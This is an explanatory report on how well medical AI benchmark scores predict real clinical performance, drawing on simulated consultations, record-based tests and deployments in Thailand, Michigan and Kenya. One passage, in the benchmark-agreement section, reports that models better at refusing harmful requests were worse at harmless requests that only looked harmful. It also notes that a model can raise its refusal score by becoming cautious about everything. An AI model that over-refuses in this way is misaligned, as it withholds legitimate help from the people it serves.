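Exams could partly compensate by including more emergencies than doctors see in practice, though each question would still count the same. They could also penalise dangerous answers, as the decision-making problems in Canada's exam did. Those problems predicted complaints better than the multiple-choice questions did, but the two formats differed in other ways, so the penalties may not be the reason.

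Few AI benchmarks for medicine are designed to account for this. Chen and colleagues found that 19 of the 56 benchmarks they examined measured only one thing, such as accuracy, and that 25 did not build safety and fairness into their design. Some newer legal tests give no credit to work that fails even one requirement, which is stricter but still doesn't distinguish a fatal mistake from a small one.

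### How common these weaknesses are

Bean and colleagues carried out the largest review of whether AI benchmarks measure what their creators say they measure. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences, mostly between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and a first screening by a language model reduced these to 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

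Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 38 per cent included material from human exams or other existing sources, which makes contamination more likely, and 27 per cent included questions chosen because they were easy to get. For scoring, 81 per cent used exact matching, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to the one in the key, and 41 per cent used no other method. Exact matching takes few resources and is consistent, but it normally gives every wrong answer the same score of zero.

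About 53 per cent of the reviewed papers offered some evidence of construct validity, and 31 per cent compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, which means many reported leads of a point or two could have been due to chance.

The review has limits. Two reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The review also omits benchmarks published only in medical or legal journals and everything since 2024, a period in which longer, more realistic tests have become more common. It surveys how researchers built tests, and a benchmark with several of these weaknesses could still rank models correctly.

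### What a high score still tells you

The best reply to all these criticisms is that models that do well on one test usually do well on others. *Benchmark correlations*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. It reports a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. Benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, agreed nearly as well as those in the same category.

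Other researchers have used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that could explain many scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and a single factor explained 75 per cent of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* attributes 90 per cent of the variation across five benchmarks to one component, even though it found almost no link between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a larger and more varied collection, and the main component explained only about half of the variation. These analyses used different models and methods, but one general ability may explain less as the tests become more varied.

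Some of the evidence concerns tasks closer to work. The research group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. According to a summary of Epoch AI's paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a typical single benchmark explained 62 per cent of the variation in time horizons, although each benchmark shared at most 13 models with METR's data. Exam scores explain far less of the variation in how well doctors or lawyers do their work. A model that scores 95 per cent on a medical exam is probably also better at talking to patients than one that scores 60.

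Much of this agreement comes from comparing very different generations of models. Children's height and vocabulary are closely related between the ages of 5 and 15 because both increase with age, but a tall ten-year-old doesn't know many more words than a short one. Similarly, Epoch AI notes that METR's data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025, and that models so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. A hospital chooses between current models, which have similar scores, so range restriction applies again. The same formula roughly estimates the effect. If the current models' scores are only a quarter as spread out as those of all models, u is ¼ and a correlation of 0.73 falls to about 0.26.

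A correlation also does not show how well the models perform. In the earlier example, a perfect exam score raised the chance of success from 53 to 56 per cent. Even if exam scores and success with patients rose together in this way across every model on the market, with a correlation close to 1, all of the models could still be unfit to work alone.

Benchmarks may also agree partly because they resemble each other as tests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and focused on the 48 that gave usable rankings. Knowledge and reasoning tests ranked the models so similarly that the two kinds of test could not be told apart. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement about twice as strongly as measuring the same ability. These results support the idea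 that scores carry general information, but they weaken any claim that a high score on a "medical reasoning" test is evidence of medical reasoning in particular.

Desai and colleagues also found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless requests that looked harmful. A professional has to do both well, but a model can raise its score on refusing harmful requests by becoming more cautious about everything.

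How far the reply applies depends on why scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so any improvement carries over to untested work. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers improve them all at once. Benchmark results would look much the same in both. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, weaker pattern in its data, which it calls "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models were unusually good at tasks that involve operating software and relatively poor at advanced mathematics and vision.

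In the deep world, a model with a better exam score should also be better at getting a clear history from a confused patient, even if its developer never trained it to do so. In the contingent world, exam scores could keep rising while that skill stayed the same until a developer decided to work on it.

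## Do models that pass medical exams manage whole consultations?

In simulated consultations, the best AI models usually reach the right diagnosis, but in most cases they leave out a question or test that the clinician who wrote the case considered necessary. Few of the studies that report low scores for models gave doctors the same test, so it is mostly unknown whether doctors would leave out fewer questions and tests. Where researchers did compare the two, the models often did better. All of this evidence comes from simulated patients, written cases and old records, so nobody's treatment depended on the results.

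### A pass mark for the whole consultation

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KlinikeBench*, tested 31 models on 333 simulated consultations. Thirty-five clinicians in Canada and China wrote the cases. Each consultation runs as follows:

1. The model reads a short briefing and a list of tools for jobs such as looking up records, ordering a scan or referring the patient.
2. It questions the patient, whose part another language model plays from a clinician's description of the character.
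3. It uses the tools, and the software logs each order or returns stored findings.
4. It records a diagnosis, which ends the consultation. The limit is 32 turns, including tool use.

A program then checks the transcript against hidden yes-or-no criteria that the clinician set for the case. To pass, a model must give an accepted diagnosis, use every required tool, respect any limits on how it uses them, and ask about every required topic. A typical case requires five tools and four topics. There is no partial credit, so the headline result is the all-criteria pass rate, the share of cases in which the model met every criterion.

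| Model | Right diagnosis | Used all required tools | Required topics asked about | Met every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 44.1% | 89.9% | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7% | 49.8% | 84.4% | 28.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 39.3% | 88.0% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.8% | 53.8% | 76.5% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 84.4% | 8.7% | 78.3% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29.4% | 13.8% | 87.8% | 8.1% |

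Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass rate, at 29.4 per cent, although it diagnosed 90.7 per cent of cases correctly. Most of the gap arises because a pass requires getting every part right in the same case. If the model asks about each required topic 89.9 per cent of the time, it will cover all four topics in a typical case about 65 per cent of the time (0.899⁴). Multiplying that by its rates for diagnosis (90.7 per cent) and tools (44.1 per cent) gives 26 per cent, which is close to the actual pass rate. This calculation assumes that the parts are independent, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Tools were the main obstacle, because even with perfect questions and diagnoses, Opus 5 could not have passed more than 44.1 per cent of cases.

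Some of the models' trouble with tools may come from the design of the test. The program checks only whether the names of the required tools appear in the transcript, not whether their results were useful. The turn limit also matters for at least one model. On 50 of the cases, raising the limit to 45 increased Grok 4.7's pass rate from 22 to 50 per cent. It used all the required tools in 80 per cent of cases, up from 46 per cent, but its diagnoses were no better. With no limit, its pass rate fell back to 30 per cent, so chance probably played a part too. Four other models gained at most 8 percentage points from extra turns, which chance could explain.

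Scores also vary between runs, so a lead of a few points is weak evidence that one model is better than another. Claude Opus 5 passed 24 per cent of 50 cases in one comparison and 34 per cent in another that appears to have used the same cases, simulated patient and judge.

The pass rule can be too strict, because a model gets no credit for a topic the patient brings up first. It can also be too lenient. After extra training, a small model, Qwen3-4B, passed a case of a dangerous heart rhythm even though parts of its conversation were gibberish.

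### What doctors would have scored

Fang and colleagues did not score doctors by the same rule, so their study has no human score to compare with 29.4 per cent. Thirty clinicians rated how realistic the conversations were, and they gave the simulated patients an average of 3.76 out of 5 for human-likeness, against 3.45 for reference conversations adapted from real ones. That is a reason to take the simulated patients seriously.

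Without a human score, we can't conclude from this result that the models are worse than doctors. A typical case has ten requirements, counting the diagnosis. A doctor who met each of them 95 per cent of the time would pass about 60 per cent of cases (0.95¹⁰), and at 90 per cent the pass rate would fall to about 35 per cent. An experienced doctor might also skip a required question because the answer was already clear from a scan.

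Some evidence suggests that doctors would lose a lot of marks. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a commentary in Nature Medicine, lists eight comparisons between AI systems and doctors. In one, Ferber and colleagues built simulated emergency cases from hospital records. On the 311 cases that both attempted, doctors requested 38.3 per cent of the relevant procedures and the AI system 53.5 per cent.

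It is also unclear how much the omissions matter. In Canada's practical exam, scores for taking histories and examining patients did not predict complaints, while scores on written problems about the most dangerous decisions did. KlinikeBench requires only a few topics, chosen by clinicians, so they may be closer to those dangerous decisions than to a long checklist. But Fang and colleagues did not test whether omitting a required topic would harm a patient.

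The result is still evidence against letting these models work alone. In seven out of ten consultations, the best model missed something a clinician had thought necessary. A hospital would want to know how many of those omissions were dangerous, which an all-criteria pass rate doesn't show.

### The same patients on paper and in conversation

KlinikeBench also tests whether skill with written cases carries over to consultations. Fang and colleagues gave several models a written summary of each patient's complaint, history, medicines and allergies, and asked for a diagnosis in a single reply. GPT-5.4 got about 67 per cent right and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 64. When the models had to talk to the patient instead, GPT-5.4 rose to 80 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro fell to 29, widening the gap between them from about 3 points to 51. GPT-4o mini, a much older and smaller model, got only 49 per cent right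 from the written summary but also beat DeepSeek V4 Pro in conversation, with 51 per cent.

DeepSeek V4 Pro covered 87.8 per cent of the required topics, so its problem was probably not a failure to ask questions. It may have struggled with the software or run out of turns. Either would be weak evidence about its medical knowledge, but a hospital that installed the model would have the same problem.

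Some of these weaknesses may be easier to fix than gaps in knowledge. Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 1,235 successful consultations by stronger models, then tested it on 50 new cases. The share of cases in which it used every required tool rose from 3 to 33 per cent, and its coverage of required topics from 40 to 78 per cent. Its diagnoses improved less, from 26 to 39 per cent, and its pass rate reached only 8 per cent. These results are consistent with Epoch AI's "contingent" world, where a skill improves once a developer trains for it.

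### Cases that unfold in stages

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual. The test falls between an exam and a consultation because the models received the facts in stages, starting with the patient's age, sex and symptoms. The models did worst at the first stage, listing possible diagnoses.

Mass General Brigham, the hospital group whose researchers led the study, announced that every model failed this stage more than 80 per cent of the time, but the paper's wording is that failure rates "often" exceeded 80 per cent. Under the strict scoring rule, an answer failed unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. If a model judges each of ten options correctly 85 per cent of the time, it will get all ten right only about 20 per cent of the time (0.85¹⁰) and fail the other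 80 per cent.

The models scored between 81 and 90 per cent overall on the study's ordinary measure of accuracy. Their scores were about 21 points lower at the first stage than at the final diagnosis. That gap is still large, but it means the models got part of the list of possible diagnoses wrong, while "80 per cent failure" suggests they had no idea what might be the matter.

The study's new overall measure makes the models look further apart than they are. Rao and colleagues plot accuracy in five kinds of task on a chart with five spokes, then divide the area of the resulting shape by the area for a perfect model. If a₁ to a₅ are the accuracies in order around the chart, the score is:

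score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

A model that is equally accurate in all five gets a score equal to the square of its accuracy, so 81 per cent becomes 0.66 and 90 per cent becomes 0.81. The published scores run from 0.64 to 0.78, about what squaring would produce, and they rank the models almost the same way as plain accuracy does (rank correlation 0.98).

Rao and colleagues left optional reasoning settings switched off, which probably lowered the newer models' scores. But they also gave each model the next set of facts, including test results, however badly it had done so far. The final diagnosis scores are therefore probably higher than they would be if the models had to order the tests themselves.

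### Real records

Clinical notes contain abbreviations, irrelevant details and non-standard phrases that exam writers would remove. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, using text from real care, including hospital notes, case reports and online consultations. DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.2 out of 100 on these tasks, though it had scored 92 on questions from the US medical licensing exam.

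The top score without worked examples was 44.8, by Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is an average of different measures for different kinds of task. The best model at judging whether one statement follows from another scored 87.6, the best at summarising 34.7, and the best at assigning standard medical codes 9.9. Wu and colleagues have no human scores for comparison, so it is hard to say whether 34.7 is poor for a summary. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) attributed both the 92 and the 44.8 to one model, and misread the 44.8 as meaning that it had handled fewer than half of the tasks.

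The models had difficulty partly because the instructions didn't fully convey what each task's creators wanted. When Wu and colleagues added five worked examples to the instructions, 91 of the 95 models improved. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 43.8 to 55.5, the highest in the study. A newly hired doctor would also need to learn a hospital's way of writing notes. BRIDGE is good evidence that a score of 92 on an exam doesn't transfer directly to work with records, but it can't show how far short of a doctor the models fell. Stronger models have since replaced all of the study's top performers.

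*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests ten newer AI systems on Med Evidence Bench, which has three levels: 319 multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines, 852 written cases with the clinical question stated, and 365 real laboratory reports from which the model must work out the problem itself. A score is the share of available points, and an answer with a dangerous error gets none.

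The ten systems scored between 0.975 and 0.997 on the guideline questions, with only seven questions separating the best from the worst. This test was saturated, so a hospital that looked only at these scores would have found the systems nearly identical. Scores varied much more on the other tasks, from 0.29 to 0.66 on the written cases and from 0.18 to 0.45 on the laboratory reports, where the best system earned more than twice as many points as the worst.

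Zhao and colleagues break down the scores on the laboratory reports by type of work. On average, the systems earned 77 per cent of the points for picking out the relevant information but only 16 per cent of those for recommending what to do. They avoided about 95 per cent of the listed dangerous errors, so most of the points they lost were for omissions.

Zhao and colleagues tested only AI systems, so it is again uncertain how much a doctor would leave out. Physicians wrote the questions and the marking criteria, and an automated grader scored the answers. Some points required naming a supporting source, which a doctor giving sound advice might not do. Longer answers also scored higher. Zhao and colleagues warn that the levels differ in format and marking as well as in difficulty, so the fall from 0.98 to 0.45 or less does not measure the effect of realism alone.

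Images are a further problem. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven chatbots 32 real cases, most of them with X-rays, and the best chatbot passed eight. Experts had picked cases with a feature they expected to mislead a model, so the low pass rate is weak evidence of how chatbots would do with ordinary patients. The overlap in their failures is more useful to know about, because all seven failed the same 11 cases and missed the same second fracture on one hip X-ray. Asking another company's model for a second opinion is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems.

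### What the patient has not said

Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, argue that models treat a symptom the patient hasn't mentioned as one the patient doesn't have. Their example is a 41-year-old woman who tells a chatbot that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that it peaked within seconds while she was lifting a suitcase, which would suggest a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a potentially fatal bleed around the brain. The chatbot doesn't ask how the headache started and recommends a routine appointment.

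This would be a serious mistake, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1 in 100 patients with a new headache has a haemorrhage, and the pain starts suddenly in 90 per cent of haemorrhages but only 10 per cent of other headaches.

- If the doctor asks and the patient says the pain came on slowly, the chance of a haemorrhage falls to about 1 in 900.
- If nobody asks and patients never volunteer the detail, the chance stays at 1 in 100.
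- If nobody asks but half of the patients with sudden pain would have mentioned it, the patient's silence lowers the chance to about 1 in 170.

Suppose also that missing a haemorrhage is 200 times as harmful as an unnecessary trip to hospital. Then a patient should go to hospital whenever the chance of a haemorrhage is above 1 in 201. A patient who has said that the pain came on slowly can stay at home, but a patient who hasn't been asked should either be asked or go to hospital. A model that takes silence to mean the pain came on slowly would send both patients home.

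The main evidence on this question comes from Auger and Scott (2026), *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*. They generated 1,000 conversations between a doctor and a patient with a headache or facial pain, spread evenly over 33 diagnoses. Some transcripts contained all the facts needed for a diagnosis, and others contained as little as a fifth of them. GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini read each transcript, listed possible diagnoses, and answered questions about tests, drugs and how soon the patient needed to be seen.

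With full transcripts, GPT-5.2's list of possible diagnoses included the true one 97.5 per cent of the time. The lists averaged about five conditions, so this is easier than naming the single correct diagnosis. When GPT-5.2 had only a fifth of the facts, its lists did not get longer, although there was much more uncertainty. It declined to decide about a test in 13.8 per cent of these answers, up from 5.2 per cent with full transcripts.

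Most worryingly, when patients had emergencies such as meningitis or a haemorrhage, GPT-5.2 recommended a routine appointment or none at all in 7.0 per cent of cases when given full transcripts and 42.9 per cent when given the sparsest ones. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 9.3 and 54.8 per cent.

The paper's abstract also states that the models advised against a lumbar puncture (a spinal tap) in 100 per cent of subarachnoid haemorrhages. The results section gives that figure only for transcripts with 40 per cent or less of the facts. The whole set has about 30 haemorrhage cases, so the figure is based on roughly a dozen transcripts at most.

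The experiment supports part of the argument. The models could answer that they were unable to decide about a test, but they rarely did. However, they could not ask the patient anything, and the question about appointments had no option to find out more. About a fifth of the simulated patients had an emergency, a far higher share than among ordinary people with headaches, so advice that looked reckless here might be less so in a clinic. Auger and Scott also write that doctors become more cautious when a history is incomplete, but they did not test this by giving the transcripts to doctors.

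Auger and Scott's question about appointments uses the same four options as Ramaswamy and colleagues' 2026 Nature Medicine test of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health. They count that study among those that rely on a few dozen textbook cases. They chose GPT-5-mini because it reportedly runs ChatGPT Health, but their results apply to the model reading a fixed transcript, whereas a person using a chatbot can answer a follow-up question.

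KlinikeBench lets models ask questions. The best ones raised about 90 per cent of the topics that clinicians considered essential, which is evidence against the idea that models don't look for missing facts. But the topics they missed could include the one that decides a case.

Sivanathan and colleagues attribute the problem to how developers train models, first to predict likely text and then to give answers people prefer. They think neither step teaches a model that missing a haemorrhage is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. This explanation is plausible, but the headache experiment doesn't test it. They also cite evidence that how a model asks questions matters. In one study, prompting models to gather more history lowered their diagnostic accuracy by as much as 11.3 per cent. In another, with 13,917 people, AI systems that worked through a structured interview before suggesting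 a diagnosis did better than ones that let the user lead.

### Where doctors took the same test

The strongest evidence against the missing-information argument comes from a hospital emergency department. Brodeur and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, with experienced doctors on 76 real cases. Other doctors judged the diagnoses without knowing which came from the model. According to epocrates, o1 did as well as or better than the doctors at every stage. When patients first arrived, it gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1 per cent of cases, compared with 50.0 to 55.3 per cent for the doctors. Its lead was largest at this stage, when the least information was available.

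This is the opposite of what we would expect if models could only cope with complete histories. However, Sivanathan and colleagues point out that even the incomplete notes from first arrival were written by clinicians who had already decided what to ask and what to record. They add that o1 was not significantly better than the doctors at including diagnoses too dangerous to miss. Its lead over the best-scoring doctors was nine cases out of 76, so the size of that lead is uncertain. Still, o1 is now an old model, and a current one would probably do better.

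In other studies, the AI system had to take the history itself. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes one in which actors played patients in 159 scenarios and typed their answers. Google's system ranked the right diagnosis first 78 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for 20 primary care doctors. In a later study with repeat visits, assessors judged 95 per cent of a Google system's first-visit plans appropriate, compared with 72 per cent of the doctors'.

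These results show that an AI system can take a useful history, at least from an actor. But Google had trained both systems further for this task, so the results don't show that a high exam score implies this ability. The doctors were also at a disadvantage because they don't normally see patients by text chat. And an actor who has learned a case may give clearer answers than a frightened patient who doesn't know which details matter.

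Doctors outperformed models in some comparisons. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* describes a prenatal diagnosis exam taken by both. The models matched or beat the doctors on recall questions. On vignettes, which required combining the history, the stage of pregnancy and test results, even the best model scored up to 25 points below the chief physician. However, the chief physician was a single, very senior doctor, and the models did as well overall as a mid-career one.

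Sivanathan and colleagues cite another test, in which models and senior doctors had to reconsider a judgment when given new information. The models did worse than the doctors. They were overconfident and rarely answered that the new information made no difference. Doctors often need to reach that conclusion, because much of what they learn from patients and test results is irrelevant to the decision.

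### Do the exam leaders lead elsewhere?

Exam-style scores could still help a hospital choose between products, even if they don't show that any of them is ready. The best support for this use is a 2026 comparison of general-purpose models and specialised clinical tools by Vishwanath and colleagues in Nature Medicine. The general-purpose models performed better, and the models that led on exam questions also led on real clinicians' queries.

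Zhao and colleagues note that critics have questioned this conclusion because the benchmarks were limited in scope. They also cite a study by Feng and colleagues with the opposite result. In that study, doctors graded answers to real questions from clinical work in their own specialties, and a specialised tool scored highest.

Med Evidence Bench doesn't settle the disagreement. OpenEvidence, a specialised tool, came seventh of ten on the written cases and first on the laboratory reports, where it still earned less than half of the available points. Zhao and colleagues had to use it through its website, under different conditions from the other systems. The ten systems' rankings on the two were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.19), but with so few systems the true figure could be anywhere from −0.51 to 0.73.

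## What happened when medical AI was used in actual care?

Researchers have rarely tested AI on patients whose treatment could depend on it. In a randomised trial with almost 10,000 patients in Kenya, clinicians who had help from a language model wrote better notes and treatment plans, but the trial couldn't show that their patients did better. Smaller studies have had encouraging results with carefully selected patients. Two earlier systems, neither a language model, showed that high accuracy in testing doesn't guarantee that a system will be useful in a clinic.

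### Retinal screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and cause blindness if nobody catches the damage early. Google built a system that looks for this damage in photographs of the retina. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2019) tested the system on about 25,000 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them clear enough to grade. It caught 97 per cent of the cases that needed a referral, compared with 74 per cent for the Thai graders, but raised slightly more false alarms.

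Beede and colleagues then watched nurses use the system in 11 Thai clinics (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). In the first six months, the system rejected 21 per cent of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room that nurses could darken, so patients' pupils stayed small and the pictures came out dim. Slow internet connections also made patients wait longer. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist on another day, and some nurses discouraged people from taking part because patients might make a long journey unnecessarily.

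Beede and colleagues did not measure the system's accuracy in these clinics, but the rejected photographs alone would have limited it. If damaged and healthy eyes are equally likely to produce a rejected photograph, a system that finds 97 per cent of the damage in clear photographs but rejects 21 per cent of all photographs will find only about 77 per cent of the damage overall (0.97 × 0.79). Finding damage in the eyes whose photographs were rejected depends on patients making the second trip.

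Later results were better. In a 2022 study of more than 7,600 patients at nine Thai clinics, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues found that the system caught 91 per cent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85 per cent for the retina specialists who checked the photographs. US regulators approved a different retinal system, IDx-DR, in 2018 to work without a doctor reading the images. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, its manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it. Retinal screening is now one of the better examples of AI working in ordinary clinics, though it is a narrow task that ends in a referral.

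### A sepsis alarm in Michigan

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and patients need treatment within hours. Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, offered those hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. The area under the curve is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

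*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model would have raised an alarm in 18 per cent of all stays and still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Only about one alarm in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

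Part of the cause was timing. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the model scored 0.87 on predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 on those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. On predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection, it did about as well as chance. The model seems to have been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, so it looks accurate in old records but adds little at the bedside.

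Epic replied that hospitals have to tune the model before they use it. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. Even a mediocre predictor can still be useful if its alarms reach someone who is ready to act on them. In a trial of the earlier model, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomised about 600 emergency patients at a Cleveland hospital, and patients whose doctors and pharmacists saw the model's warnings got antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner.

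### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a supervised internship. An officer may see five or six patients an hour with no specialist to consult. In early 2024 Penda gave its officers a button that sent their notes to a language model for comments. The officers used it in only about 60 per cent of visits, and often ignored advice that was correct.

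*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, the version that replaced it. The tool runs in the background on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Whenever an officer finishes a section of the record, such as the history or the diagnosis, it checks the notes and shows one of three colours. Green means no concerns, yellow marks a comment the officer can open or ignore, and red marks a warning the officer must acknowledge before going on.

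Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first checked the notes when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also raised red alerts over gaps in the history that no busy officer could have filled. Penda valued speed over the extra reasoning ability of slower models, because advice that arrives after the decision is useless. Exam scores don't measure whether advice arrives in time or whether a busy officer can act on it.

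The 2025 study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians, about half of whom had AI Consult. Independent doctors reviewed the notes for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 32 per cent fewer errors in taking histories, 10 per cent fewer in ordering tests, 16 per cent fewer in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that, without the tool, the reviewers found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half, which left plenty of room for improvement.

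Patients didn't clearly notice a difference. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of those who had seen a clinician who had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of other patients, a gap that could be due to chance.

Some of the reduction in errors may reflect more complete notes. AI Consult prompts officers to write more, and someone reading the record can't distinguish an officer who asked the right question but didn't write down the answer from one who never asked. The drop in treatment errors was 13 per cent when doctors did the grading and 22 per cent when GPT-4.1 did. The researchers came mainly from Penda and OpenAI, which both had an interest in the result.

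### The randomised trial

A largely separate team then ran a randomised trial at Penda's clinics between April and July 2025 (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. They randomised officers instead of patients because an officer who learned something from the tool would still remember it when treating the next patient without it.

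The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Researchers phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family doctors judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

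The panel also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for their diagnoses, the completeness of their notes and their treatment plans. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0 per cent). After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95 per cent confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) ranged from a 45 per cent reduction to an 8 per cent increase.

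Public accounts of the trial tend to give only one of these results. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw percentages, in which the AI group did slightly worse. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23 per cent decrease in failures that wasn't statistically significant.

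### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The likely explanation is that the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics, because officers were randomised and they work at particular sites. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at places like Zimmerman, perhaps because sicker people go there, the AI group will have more failures even if the tool helps everywhere.

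An example with invented numbers shows how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

The tool reduces failures at both clinics, but the combined figures make it look harmful because three-quarters of the patients who got it were at the clinic with more failures. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for the clinic means comparing patients who got the tool with those who didn't within each clinic, then averaging the results.

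Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, though differences between individual officers could have contributed. The adjusted figure, which was their main analysis, is the better guide to the tool's effect. Their estimates for individual sites favoured the tool at 14 of the 16. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their model pulls each site's estimate towards the overall average and there were only about 12 failures per site.

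### What the trial could have detected

A result that isn't statistically significant can mean that a treatment does nothing, or that the trial was too small to see what it does. The number of patients needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of a 5 per cent risk of a false positive and 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect.

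Suppose AI Consult cuts treatment failure by a quarter, from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent. The sum in brackets is then 0.0344 and the difference squared is 0.000025, so the trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group before allowing for clustering. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so another patient of that officer adds less information than a patient of a new one. Agweyu and colleagues assumed that this raises the number needed by half, to about 16,200 patients per group, or more than 32,000 in all. They analysed 9,347 patients.

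The researchers had planned for a much larger effect, a fall in the failure rate from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Detecting that effect required about 2,300 patients per group, or 7,700 in total after allowing for clustering and for losing a tenth of the patients, so their target of 9,000 was ample. But few treatments in primary care halve the failure rate, and there was no strong reason to expect that from a tool that cut treatment errors by 13 per cent. If the tool actually reduced failures by a quarter, a trial of this size had only about a one in three chance of detecting it.

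The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. At four US cents per patient, preventing five failures per 1,000 would be very good value.

There may never be a conclusive trial of whether the AI reduces deaths and hospital admissions. In this trial, 17 patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group died or were admitted to hospital. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The sample-size formula gives about 140,000, before adjusting for clustering, to detect a reduction of roughly a quarter in deaths and admissions.

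### Why better plans may not have helped patients

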